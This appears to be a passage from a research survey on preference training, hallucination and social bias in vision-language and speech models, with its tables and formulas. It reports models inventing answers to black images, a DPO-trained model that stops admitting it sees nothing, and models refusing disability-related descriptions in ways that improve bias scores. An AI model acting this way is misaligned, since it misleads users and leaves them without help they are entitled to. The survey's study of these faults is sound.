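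Hong and Quan also examined why models invent answers. One score measures how much the black image increases the probability of statements such as "the image is completely black". Another measures how much it changes the probabilities of the words in the answer. If both scores are high and the model still invents an answer, they call this "visual sycophancy". The term is misleading because no user pressures the model, and they say they use it in a narrow sense. Visual sycophancy made up 28.1% of all cases. In another 18.6%, the black image hardly changed the answer's probabilities, which is closer to language bias.

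Hong and Quan then tried to reduce the problem in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO. They used 3,087 pairs, with the model's answer to the real image as the chosen response and its answer to the black image as the rejected one. Accuracy fell only from 72.1% to 71.1%, but the blind shortcut rate rose from 45.8% to 99.7%, and the trained model almost never responded that it could not see anything.

A second attempt rewarded successful step-by-step reasoning over the original wrong answers. Overall accuracy fell to 61.4%. Accuracy rose by 24 points on complex questions but dropped from 85.4% to 46.3% on questions about whether an object was present, because the model became too cautious.

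Hong and Quan conclude that DPO changed which answer the model preferred without changing how it used the image. The way they chose the training pairs suggests a simpler explanation for the first failure. They used an early version of their method, which wrongly labelled many refusals as visual sycophancy. On the test questions, this version gave that label to 72.4% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses, and almost two thirds of the labelled responses were refusals. If the training questions were similar, most of the rejected answers were correct statements that the image was black, and DPO worked as designed when it made such statements less likely.

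The recipe is close to NaPO's, which also rejects answers produced without the image. But NaPO is meant to reject guesses, gives less weight to doubtful pairs, and keeps the original preference data alongside the new pairs. Hong and Quan used plain DPO, and their loss, unlike OmniDPO's, didn't compare the same answer with and without the image. Their model could fit the training data by never mentioning a missing image, much as LLaVA could fit most of the sycophancy data by never changing its answer.

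The difference may also be smaller than it appears, because the studies used different tests. Zhang, Tang and colleagues did not report how often their model invents answers to a black image, so NaPO could have the same side effect. To help settle the question, researchers could repeat Hong and Quan's training without the mislabelled refusals and run their black-image test on models trained with NaPO or mDPO.

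## Social bias in answers about people in images

A multimodal LLM can read a photograph correctly and still give a socially biased answer about the people in it. Suppose a photograph shows a man and a woman in identical hospital scrubs, and the user asks which one is the doctor without suggesting an answer. A model that keeps picking the man is relying on gender, which is no evidence of who the doctor is. Preference training can reduce this bias if developers mark stereotyped answers as rejected, but it can also add bias if the people who compare answers prefer the stereotype.

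### Tests with matched images

Ordinary photographs are poorly suited to measuring social bias because the people in them differ in many ways at once. If a model calls a male lawyer confident and a female lawyer friendly, the reason may be their posture rather than their gender. Researchers therefore use counterfactual images, which match except for one trait of the person shown.

PAIRS is a dataset of 200 AI-generated images that look like photographs. Each scene has four versions, one each with a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. The scenes include jobs, everyday activities and situations that could suggest a crime. SocialCounterfactuals is a larger dataset that shows people in different occupations.

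For an image m, its counterfactual m′, a question q and an answer y, a simple measure of bias is

$$\text{bias} = \big|\,\pi(y \mid m,q) - \pi(y \mid m',q)\,\big|$$

*Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model has to label an image of a legal secretary as either "legal secretary" or "lawyer". The correct answer has a probability of 93.7%, which falls to 77.3% when only the person's gender changes. The bias is the difference, 16.4 percentage points.

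A useful test measures accuracy as well as bias, because a model that calls everyone a lawyer has a bias of zero, treating both versions of the image equally, but is wrong about both. The datasets also cover few groups. PAIRS includes only two genders and two races, so it can't be used to measure how a model treats anyone else.

### Four kinds of bias

Unequal treatment means that a model's answers about two people differ because of a social trait that should not matter, as in the example of the legal secretary.

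A model can also make claims about a person that the image does not support. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B a picture of a woman in glasses and a blazer. When the prompt added that she might have a vision impairment, the model interpreted her direct gaze as a way of compensating for poor sight. Another model described a man's slurred speech, which a still image cannot show.

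Stereotyped wording is harder to detect because the description may be accurate. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a model ended its description of a picture of a female chief executive by calling her an attractive subject for the photo. Their method replaced this with remarks about her competence and professional appearance.

Refusal can also be a form of bias. Pixtral-12B described a picture of a man in a checkered shirt and apron, but refused to describe the same picture when the prompt mentioned a possible vision impairment.

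These faults need different tests. A model that invents emotional problems for everyone would pass a test of equal treatment despite making unsupported claims, and a model that refuses to describe anyone with a disability would pass a test for stereotypes about disabled people.

### Training models to answer "equal"

*Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (Lan, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) tests models with questions about groups instead of individuals. A typical question is which gender can do a better job as a computer scientist, with the options "both", "male", "female", "woman", "man", "equal", "similar" and "same". The model sees no image, one image of a man or a woman, or one of each. Its instructions describe the images as a reference, not strong evidence.

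The fairness score is the share of answers that are "both", "equal", "similar" or "same". A model could choose one of these and still lean strongly towards men or women, so Lan and colleagues also compare the probabilities of the male and female answers. If p is the male share of the two, the distance from an even split is

$$D = p\log(2p) + (1-p)\log\big(2(1-p)\big)$$

An even split gives 0, a split of 72 to 28 gives about 0.10, and a split of 80 to 20 gives about 0.19.

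For preference training, the chosen answer y_w is always one of the "equal" options, and the rejected answer y_l names a gender or race. The loss adds the distance D to a version of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,q)\big) + 0.5\,D$$

D is a KL divergence, but unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, it pulls the probabilities of "male" and "female" together. The printed loss has no reference model, so nothing in it explicitly limits how far the model can change.

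Lan and colleagues compared this training with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and with RES-FAIR, their method for editing a model's internal activations without retraining. The table shows gender fairness scores on PAIRS.

| Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO with KL term | RES-FAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
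| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Preference training raised the scores of three models but lowered that of LLaVA-NeXT-13B, which answered "equal" less often after training. When it did choose a gender, its answers were closer to an even split between male and female, with the distance from an even split falling from 0.201 to 0.101. Whether the model became fairer depends on which of these two measures matters more.

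The drop from 0.77 to 0.70 amounts to about 12 of the 176 questions. Lan and colleagues give no standard deviations for the larger models, but those for the smaller models after the same training range from 0.04 to 0.12, so chance could explain much of the drop. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered LLaVA-NeXT's score, so the preference loss is not the only possible cause. There are no results for DPO without the KL term, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

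RES-FAIR scored highest on all four models. It takes intermediate vectors from the last layers of the model and checks whether each would lead to an "equal" answer or a gendered one. It then averages each group to get a fair direction and a biased direction. When the model answers a new question, the method removes the part of its activations along the biased direction and strengthens the part along the fair direction. The published formula, taken literally, would keep only the fair part and erase almost everything else the model had computed. The code probably does something milder, because Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on general questions about images hardly changed (80.1% before and 80.0% after).

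### Whether "equal" is the fair answer

A model that answers "same" to every question gets a perfect fairness score, and the DPO data train models to answer this way. That is a good answer when the question is who makes a better computer scientist. But one question template is about which gender is more likely to commit crimes, and answering "men" counts as biased even though men commit more recorded crime than women in most countries.

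Lan and colleagues checked for this problem in RES-FAIR with 20 questions about real average differences, such as which gender has more muscle mass. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered 18 correctly before the edit and 19 after it. They did not run this check on the models trained with DPO, where the risk is probably greater.

The images also make the score harder to interpret. When LLaVA-NeXT-13B was given only a picture of a man, it chose male answers more often than it did without an image. The picture may have triggered a stereotype, or the model may have answered as if the question were about the person shown. In the second case, a model that relies more on its images would get a worse fairness score.

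The options also don't let the model decline the question or say that gender is a poor guide to an individual's ability. The test doesn't measure how the model treats an actual person, either. A model could learn to say that men and women make equally good doctors and still pick the man when a user asks who the doctor is.

### How models respond to a mention of disability

Disability is often invisible, so Panda and colleagues kept the image the same and changed the prompt. They asked 15 models to describe the person in each of the 200 PAIRS images, and then to do so again considering that the person might have a disability. Nine categories of disability gave 1,800 pairs of descriptions for each model.

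A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared the two descriptions and looked for unsupported inferences, stereotypes, pitying language and refusals. On a sample of 120 responses, it agreed with human annotators about unsupported inferences 90% of the time. The sample covered only vision impairment, so the model's accuracy on other disabilities is less certain.

Unsupported inference was by far the most common fault apart from longer answers. It appeared in 94% of Gemma-3-4B's descriptions and 39% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, while stereotypes and pitying language stayed below 5% for most models. The models made more unsupported inferences about men than about women, and more about white people than about Black people. Black women, who often face bias, received the most literal descriptions and so were described more accurately on this measure.

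Panda and colleagues then tried a targeted prompt that still mentioned the disability but asked for a factual, neutral description without assumptions or stereotypes. For six of the models, the table shows the percentage of descriptions with unsupported inferences and the percentage of refusals.

| Model | Inferences, original prompt | Refusals, original prompt | Inferences, targeted prompt | Refusals, targeted prompt |
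|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1 | 22.3 | 0.0 | 40.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 42.8 | 34.8 | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.3 | 0.2 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.8 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt therefore removed most of the unsupported inferences. The models could already describe the person factually, but a mention of disability led them to speculate instead. The original prompt partly invited this by asking the model to consider the disability when describing the picture, so some of the measured bias may come from trying to follow that instruction.

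### DPO with neutral captions

Panda and colleagues also used DPO on two of the smaller models, InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They took 1,045 photographs from COCO, a widely used image dataset, each showing one person, and generated a neutral caption and a disability-aware caption for each. When the judge found a fault in the disability-aware caption, they used the neutral caption as the chosen answer and the disability-aware caption as the rejected one.

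According to the paper, DPO gave larger and more stable improvements than prompting and eliminated stereotypes and pitying language. However, the January 2026 version gives no figures for DPO in the main text or the appendix, so readers cannot check the comparison. DPO also had little room to improve on prompting. In the main test, the targeted prompt alone had already reduced unsupported inferences to 4.8% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 1.9% in InternVL3-2B, and stereotypes and pitying language to zero in both.

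Even good results would leave it unclear what the models had learned. The chosen caption is the one the model writes when nobody mentions a disability, so a model can do well in training by ignoring what the user said, without learning which information is relevant. The test would not reveal this, because the judge cannot see the image and its only source of facts is the neutral description, so a model could earn a perfect score by repeating that description word for word.

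Ignoring the user would be harmful in other situations. If someone photographs a restaurant entrance and explains that a friend uses a wheelchair, a helpful answer mentions the two steps at the door and the ramp around the side, even though a neutral caption might omit both. The guidelines that Panda and colleagues compiled allow for this, since they recommend mentioning a disability when it is visible and relevant to the scene. Their evaluation doesn't test that principle because the prompts always introduce the disability.

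A pair enters the training data only if the disability-aware caption has a fault, so the data contain no cases in which using disability information made the caption better. Adding such cases would give the model examples for learning when to use that information. A test could use pictures with a white cane or a hearing aid and check whether the trained model still mentions the object when it is relevant.

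### How refusals improve bias scores

GPT-4o had the lowest rate of unsupported inference in the audit, at 2.7%, but it fully or partly refused to describe about 42% of the images when the prompt mentioned a disability. Refusals lower the bias score because they contain no speculation about the person. They also leave the user without a description, and they can be unequal treatment themselves, since the model describes the same image when the prompt doesn't mention a disability.

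Refusals explain only part of GPT-4o's low rate of unsupported inferences. If all of these inferences came from the 58% of cases in which it did not refuse, the rate among those answers was still only about 5%. Refusals had a larger effect on the result for Mistral Small 3.1, which refused about 35% of the time. Its overall rate was 42.8%, but the rate among the descriptions it gave was about 66%. MiniCPM-o 2.6 never refused and had a rate of 44.1%, slightly above Mistral's overall rate but well below its rate when it answered.

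Bias can be reduced without increasing refusals. With the targeted prompt, Mistral's inferences and refusals both fell sharply. GPT-4o mini appears to be an exception, since its refusals rose from 22% to 41%, but the published figures may contain a mistake. Its results for answer length and respectful language with the targeted prompt match GPT-4o's to two decimal places, which is unlikely for two different models.

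A fair comparison would report both the refusal rate and the rate of bias among the remaining answers. This matters especially for preference training, because a judge who looks only for bias will prefer a refusal to a useful description with one doubtful phrase, and a model trained on many such choices would learn to refuse.

### Steering and decoding as alternatives to preference training

Some methods leave the model's weights alone and correct its behaviour while it answers. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, introduced direct steering optimization, which learns a small adjustment to the model's activations. If h is an activation vector, the adjusted vector is

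$$\hat{h} = h + \lambda\,(a \odot h + b)$$

where a and b are learned vectors and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The strength λ can vary from 0 to 1 after training, so a developer can choose how much bias reduction to apply without training a new model.

As in the example with the two people in scrubs, the model sees a man and a woman with the same occupation and must say, for instance, which one is the doctor. The bias for each occupation is the absolute difference between the percentages of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical choices. If the model picks the man as the doctor in 70% of cases and the woman in 30%, the bias is 40 percentage points. The final score averages these absolute differences over all occupations, so a preference for male doctors cannot cancel out a preference for male nurses.

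Reinforcement learning finds a and b. An answer gets a reward of −1 if it matches the model's more common choice for that occupation, and +1 otherwise. In the example, picking the man gets −1 until the model picks the woman equally often. A limit on the KL divergence from the original model protects the model's other abilities, and a further penalty keeps the adjustment small. The method needs only 600 training examples.

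The table shows results on SocialCounterfactuals in percent. Accuracy is the score on questions in which only one of the two people has the occupation. MMMU is the test of university-level questions about images.

| Model | Bias | Accuracy | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.8 | 96.5 | 46.0 |
| with DSO, λ = 0.2 | 15.4 | 95.7 | 44.9 |
| with DSO, λ = 1 | 8.7 | 80.0 | 37.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.5 | 95.4 | 46.7 |
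| with DSO, λ = 1 | 15.0 | 95.4 | 47.3 |

A light adjustment removed about 40% of Qwen's bias with little loss of ability, while the full adjustment made the model much worse at recognizing occupations. Gemma kept its abilities even with the full adjustment. A prompt asking for unbiased answers hardly helped either model, and it raised the bias of Llama 3.2 11B from 30.2 to 39.2 points. Prompting worked much better in the disability audit, perhaps because a model can follow an instruction not to speculate within a single answer, whereas balanced choices only show up across many answers.

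The bias score can fail to distinguish the most helpful answer from a random choice. When both people are doctors, the most helpful answer is that both are, and a model that says so gets a bias of zero. A model that picks either person at random also gets zero.

Counterfactual ensemble decoding, from Xiao and colleagues, applies the idea of matched images inside the model. They train simple classifiers on 1,000 photographs per social group to find the direction in the vision encoder's output that corresponds to an attribute such as gender. For a new photograph of a woman, the method shifts the image's representation towards "man" and runs the model on both versions. It then combines the two next-word predictions at the backbone layer where they differ most. The method doesn't require editing the photograph, but each additional group adds computation in the language model.

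On GenderBias-VL, a test built on choices between occupations such as legal secretary and lawyer, the method reduced bias from 23.2 to 7.9 points in LLaVA-1.5 and from 15.7 to 4.1 in Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 77.7% to 76.0%. Asking Qwen3-VL to explain possible biases before answering reduced its bias to 7.4 points but lowered its accuracy to 69.9%.

Balance across racial groups is not always a sufficient goal. When LLaVA-1.5 had to choose which of several faces belonged to a terrorist, it picked the Black person 39% of the time and the white person 12%. With counterfactual decoding, the figures were 29% and 25%. The choices are more even, but the model still identifies someone as a terrorist from their face. It should refuse to choose, but the bias score does not take this into account.

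Neither team compared its method with DPO, so Lan and colleagues' experiment with RES-FAIR is the only direct comparison with preference training here. It favours editing activations, but its test has the problems described above. Steering and decoding suit cases where developers can name the bias in advance, because both need labelled groups. Preference training can in principle correct any fault a judge recognizes, including stereotyped wording that fits no fixed set of options.

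### When preference data add bias

The clearest evidence that preference training can increase social bias comes from video generators, not from models that answer questions. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu et al., 2025) compared two video generators with versions that other developers had further trained on rewards learned from human preferences. The prompts described a person doing one of 42 activities, such as baking or reading. Some prompts gave the person's ethnicity, but none gave a gender. Three vision-language models judged the gender and ethnicity of the person in each video.

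Preference training made video models that were already heavily biased somewhat worse. When the prompt gave an ethnicity, the share of men rose from about 74% in ModelScope to 76% in InstructVideo, and from 88% in VideoCrafter-2 to 92% in T2V-Turbo. When the prompt gave no ethnicity, the chance that two random videos showed people from different ethnic groups fell from 5.4% to 2.7% in the first pair of models and from 12.5% to 11.2% in the second.

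The preference data may itself be a source of bias. In HPDv2, a dataset of human choices between images, Cai and colleagues looked at pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. Annotators more often preferred the image of the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, a similar dataset, they more often preferred the image of the woman for 11 of 18 activities, but this is weak evidence, since coin flips would give 11 or more about a quarter of the time. White people accounted for the largest share of preferred images in both datasets, at 43% in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, although this may partly reflect how often they appeared.

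Annotators chose the image that seemed to fit the caption best. They were not asked which gender they preferred, but a reward model trained on their choices can still learn to score an image of a man fishing above one of a woman fishing. In a further experiment, Cai and colleagues trained a video generator with different reward models, and those that favoured men or women shifted the videos towards the gender they favoured. This supports the view that the reward caused the change. Results from the ready-made models are harder to interpret, because their additional training also differed in other ways.

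The same mechanism is plausible but unproven in models that answer questions. An annotator comparing two descriptions of a chief executive may prefer the stereotyped one because it sounds more natural. Researchers could check this by running counterfactual tests on the same model before and after general preference training.

### Balanced preference optimization

Ordinary preference training makes one answer more likely than another, which is the wrong aim when both should be equally likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the loss to reward balance in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*. Their work also concerns generation, by models that can both interpret and create images.

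If p is the model's probability of generating an image, its odds are p/(1 − p). For the prompt "a photo of a nurse", let y_1 be an image of a woman and y_2 an image of a man, and let R be the odds of y_1 divided by the odds of y_2. The balanced preference loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bal}} = \log\Big(1 + \big(\sigma(\log R) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big)$$

When the two images are equally likely, R is 1, σ(log R) is 0.5 and the loss is zero. If the image of the woman has nine times the odds, σ(log R) is 0.9 and the loss is about 0.15. The loss is the same if the image of the man has nine times the odds. By contrast, the DPO loss keeps falling as the model's preference for the chosen answer grows.

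Liu, Chen and colleagues made training images with another generator, using prompts that named a gender or race, then paired the images with neutral prompts. They fine-tuned VILA-U, an open model, on these balanced data before applying the new loss. To measure bias, they generated 160 images for each of 50 occupations and averaged the differences between the groups' shares. The table shows the results, where lower is better, for training that targeted gender, race or their combination.

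| Version of VILA-U | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| with a prompt asking for diversity | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| with fine-tuning on balanced images | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| with balanced preference optimization | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

A gender score of 0.89 means that about 19 of every 20 images for an occupation show the same gender, while a score of 0.25 means that about five in eight do. Nearly all of this improvement came from the balanced images, since fine-tuning on them alone reached 0.27. Fine-tuning alone also did better than the preference loss on race. In the gender experiment, the preference loss raised one measure of image quality and diversity to 2.10, from 1.85 after fine-tuning. Correcting for gender left the race score at 0.50.

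Training the model to interpret the balanced images, instead of generating them, lowered its gender bias only from 0.89 to 0.83. Janus, another model of this type, often declined to state a gender for an occupation when asked in text, but its generated images had a gender bias of 0.87.

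## Social bias triggered by a speaker's voice

Social bias triggered by a voice usually affects the user, whereas bias in describing a photograph usually affects someone in the picture. Suppose two people ask a voice assistant, in the same words, how to negotiate a higher salary. One gets a script with figures to quote, and the other gets a reminder to be confident. If the only difference is the second person's foreign accent, the assistant has shown social bias, even though neither answer looks wrong by itself.

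### What a transcript removes

In older voice assistants, a speech recognizer turns the recording into text and a language model answers the text, so the language model never receives the speaker's accent, pitch or apparent age. The recognizer may still make more mistakes with some voices. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, cite an audit in which five commercial recognizers had a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

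*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that models with an audio encoder keep the speaker's accent, emotion and speaking style, which can then influence the answer. A speaker can't easily hide their voice the way someone typing can leave out their name and gender.

Bias in a spoken conversation can come from what the user says or from how it sounds. If a model assumes that a nurse in the user's story is a woman, it would make the same error from a transcript. If its answer changes when a man tells the story instead of a woman, the cause is the voice. To isolate the effect of the voice, researchers can use voice cloning, in which a text-to-speech system uses a short recording of a person to read any sentence in that person's voice. This produces recordings of the same words in different voices, the audio equivalent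 of counterfactual images.

### Less helpful answers to some accents

In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 questions about situations such as asking for a raise, renting a home or reporting a safety problem, and made a second version of each with hesitations. They used voice cloning to record every version in a male-sounding and a female-sounding voice for each of six English accents: Chinese, Eastern European, Indian, Latin American, mainstream US and southern British. They played the resulting 960 recordings to three models, LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, for a total of 2,880 controlled interactions.

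Gemini 3 Flash rated the text of each answer from 1 to 5, with no information about whose voice had asked the question. Average helpfulness across the 12 voices ranged from 3.15 for answers to the Eastern European woman to 3.62 for answers to the southern British woman. Answers to the Eastern European man averaged 0.38 points higher than those to the Eastern European woman.

The models were not rude to anyone, and 88% of the judge's pairwise comparisons for respectfulness were ties. Low-rated answers were shorter and more generic, with a median of 269 characters for answers rated 1 or 2 and 517 for those rated 4 or 5. Almost all of the low ratings went to OmniVinci and LFM2-Audio, while Qwen3-Omni received only four out of 879.

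Poor speech recognition does not explain the whole pattern. OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni transcribed every accent about equally well, and Eastern European voices were among those they transcribed most accurately. LFM2-Audio, however, had a word error rate of 57% for Eastern European voices and 15% for southern British ones, partly because it sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it. It also had the largest gap in helpfulness between accents, so poor recognition may account for some of its bias.

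The models also identified accents correctly only 19.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing, and nearly always answered "US English". A developer who tested only accent identification would wrongly conclude that accents could not affect a model's answers.

The evidence for an accent effect in the AI judge's ratings is fairly weak. Across all 2,880 ratings, helpfulness did not differ significantly between accents (p = 0.33). In direct comparisons, answers to Eastern European voices won 142 times and lost 192 times (p = 0.007). However, this accent was singled out because it did worst of the six, and correcting for six tests raises the p-value to about 0.04. Each accent also had only two cloned voices, so those two speakers or the cloning could have caused the difference instead of the accent.

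*From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same three models, measured how closely each answer matched the question in meaning. LFM2-Audio's answers to the Eastern European woman matched the question more closely than its answers to the man, but were 18 words shorter on average.

### Human raters and AI judges

Human ratings showed a clearer difference in helpfulness between accents than the AI judge's ratings did. Eighteen people picked the most and least helpful answers from sets of four answers to the same question, without knowing which voice had asked it. The AI judge did the same with all six answers at once.

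Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues analysed both sets of choices with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. The model assigns each accent a "worth", π, and the probability that an answer to accent i beats an answer to accent j is π_i/(π_i + π_j). In the human ratings, worth ranged from 0.249 for Indian English to 0.114 for Eastern European, with US English at 0.202. The Eastern European and Chinese accents both scored significantly below US English. In the AI judge's ratings, worth ranged only from 0.151 to 0.184, and no accent differed significantly from US English.

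The logarithm of worth plays the same role as the reward in Bradley-Terry, so the difference in reward between the best and worst accents is log(0.249/0.114) = 0.78 for the human raters and log(0.184/0.151) = 0.20 for the AI judge. A person would prefer the answer to the Indian voice over the answer to the Eastern European one about 69% of the time, while the AI judge's largest preference between any two accents is about 55%. The human figures come from only 18 people, so a few raters' tastes could have affected them. But the human raters and the AI judge mostly agreed on direction. On 44 sets that both rated, they picked the same worst answer 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

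An AI judge that barely distinguishes specific advice from polite generalities will label many pairs that differ in this way almost at random, and a model trained on these labels will learn little about the difference. Human labels would help with this, but an ordinary preference pair would still compare only two answers to the same recording. If both answers to the Eastern European speaker are vague, the labeller picks the less vague one, and nothing in the data indicates that another speaker got a better answer.

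A judge that hears the recording may have its own bias against the voice, so letting it listen is not an obvious solution. Audio judges also have more basic weaknesses. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) reports that they did poorly on a test involving emotion when rating answers one at a time, and that some strongly favoured an answer because of its position.

### How much bias comes from the backbone

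A speech model can also inherit bias from the text model it is built on. *VoiceBBQ* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a spoken version of BBQ, a text benchmark in which a model reads a short passage about people and answers a question that invites a stereotype. Some passages contain the answer, and for others the right response is "unknown". Sixteen synthetic voices read each passage aloud, four for each combination of male or female and American or British. Averaging the model's results across voices measures bias from content, and comparing results between voices measures bias from sound.

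Qwen2-Audio's bias scores largely followed the pattern of its text backbone. Across 11 categories such as age, religion and disability, the two models' scores correlated at about 0.84 when the passage didn't contain the answer and 0.85 when it did. For LLaMA-Omni, the correlations were only 0.62 and 0.30, probably because its speech training used a separate dataset that changed its behavior. All the bias scores are negative, which on BBQ's original scale means that answers lean against the stereotype. The correlations therefore suggest that a pattern carries over from text to speech, but they don't suggest that this pattern is prejudice.

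Qwen2-Audio's scores changed little with the speaker, while LLaMA-Omni's differed by up to 7.3 percentage points between male and female voices. Choi, Oh and colleagues had expected Qwen2-Audio to be more sensitive, because its audio encoder was trained together with the rest of the model and LLaMA-Omni's was frozen. Two models are too few to establish which design is safer.

### Whether voice adds to the bias in text

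Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, asked eight models about the speaker directly. They used 1,370 recordings in which men and women say the same things, matched for accent, length and age range. The model had to choose which of two terms fits the speaker better, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant". If N(m, M) is the number of times it chose the male-stereotyped term for a man, and the other counts follow the same pattern, the bias is

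$$\text{log odds ratio} = \log \frac{N(m,M)\,N(f,F)}{N(f,M)\,N(m,F)}$$

A score of zero means no association. From speech, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63 for professions, so the odds of choosing the male-stereotyped job were about 1.9 times as high for men as for women. When the model received the same words as text with a typical male or female first name, the score was 0.23, which means the odds were about 1.3 times as high. On average, voice raised the score by 0.11 for professions and 0.14 for adjectives, with GPT-4o Audio as the main exception. Part of this increase may be because a voice indicates gender more strongly than a name does.

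Models that were better at recognizing gender were also more biased. LLaMA-Omni and Voxtral could not reliably tell men from women and showed no significant bias. This seems to contradict VoiceBBQ, where LLaMA-Omni was the model whose answers changed with the voice, but VoiceBBQ's questions are about people in a passage, not the speaker. LLaMA-Omni's answers may have changed because it misrecognized some of the speech, without inferring anything about the speaker.

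Holtermann and colleagues argue that voice access can amplify discrimination because the people who need it most are the most exposed. Voice access helps people who have difficulty typing or reading, including some older and disabled users. In their survey of 1,000 US adults, 34% said they would use chatbots more if they could speak to them, but 43.6% said they would avoid a system that inferred traits such as gender or ethnicity to shape its answers. About 43% of people who had never used a chatbot were strongly concerned about such inferences, compared with 8% of daily users.

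If worried people stay away, developers will get feedback mainly from less worried users, whose preference data could underrepresent the problem. This effect on the data is plausible, but the survey measured attitudes, not the feedback people give.

### Open-ended tasks with real speakers

Forcing a model to choose between two stereotyped terms can produce a bias that would not appear in normal use. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) therefore let 12 models answer freely, and used human recordings instead of synthetic speech. The gender test used recordings of 91 actors reading the same 12 sentences, and the accent test used recordings of 406 people from six first-language groups reading the same paragraph.

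A text model extracted details from each answer, such as the recommended hobby or the occupation of a character. For two groups with shares P_1(v) and P_2(v) of each detail v, the bias score is

$$100 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |P_1(v) - P_2(v)|$$

A score of 0 means both groups get the same mix of answers, and 100 means the answers never overlap. For tasks with several details, the score is an average. The table shows the gender scores of two models and the average gender and accent scores of all 12 models.

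| Task | DeSTA2.5, gender | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, gender | Average, gender | Average, accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies | 45.9 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 12.3 |
| Write a story | 19.4 | 2.5 | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| Profile a shopper | 28.8 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| Cast an actor | 22.2 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Review a job candidate | 7.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

DeSTA2.5 tended to suggest cooking and yoga to women, and hiking and martial arts to men. Its score of 46 means that the groups' answers overlap by 54% under the formula of Lin and colleagues, who nevertheless describe them as barely overlapping. The gap is still large, given that everyone read the same sentences.

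The low bias scores for reviewing job candidates are weak evidence of fairness, because most models rated nearly everyone as moderately competent and worth average pay, which left little room for ratings to differ between speakers. Some of the high scores may come from the instructions. The hobby task includes an instruction to use the "implicit context from the audio", and the shopping task requires a customer profile based on one spoken line. A model that follows these instructions has little information to use except the voice.

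### Differences between languages

The language someone speaks also affects how well a model's safeguards work. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RedVox, a benchmark of harmful and stereotyped requests that volunteers recorded in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. In one example, a person says aloud that women are less logical than men and asks in writing whether this might be true.

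Across eight models, 5.1% of answers in English were unsafe, compared with 10.0% in the other languages. Voxtral's rate reached 28% in Spanish and French. All five languages have plenty of training data, so the gap could be wider for less common ones.

RedVox mainly tests what people say, but it also tested the effect of the voice itself and found little. Differences between native and non-native speakers of English were negligible or not significant in five of the eight models, and there was no systematic difference between men and women. The largest effect was in GPT-realtime-2, which more often misunderstood non-native speakers and gave harmless but irrelevant answers.

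In tests with synthetic voices and two older models, Aloufi and colleagues did find that accent affected responses to unsafe requests. Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2-Audio answered harmless requests in a neutral tone whatever the accent, but the safety of their answers to harmful requests varied more with accent. For Phi-4, the gap was largest between African accents and English or American ones. RedVox had too few non-native speakers to rule out such effects.

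### When an answer should depend on the voice

Giving every voice the same answer is not always right. In *Acoustic-Based Gender Differentiation in Speech-Aware Language Models*, Choi, Seol and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,151 questions of three kinds and had four male and four female synthetic voices read them. Gender is irrelevant to the first kind, such as which restaurant to choose. The second kind offers a stereotypically male option and a stereotypically female one. In the third kind, the correct answer depends on the speaker's sex or gender, as with "What are my sex chromosomes?" or questions about the rules of some sports.

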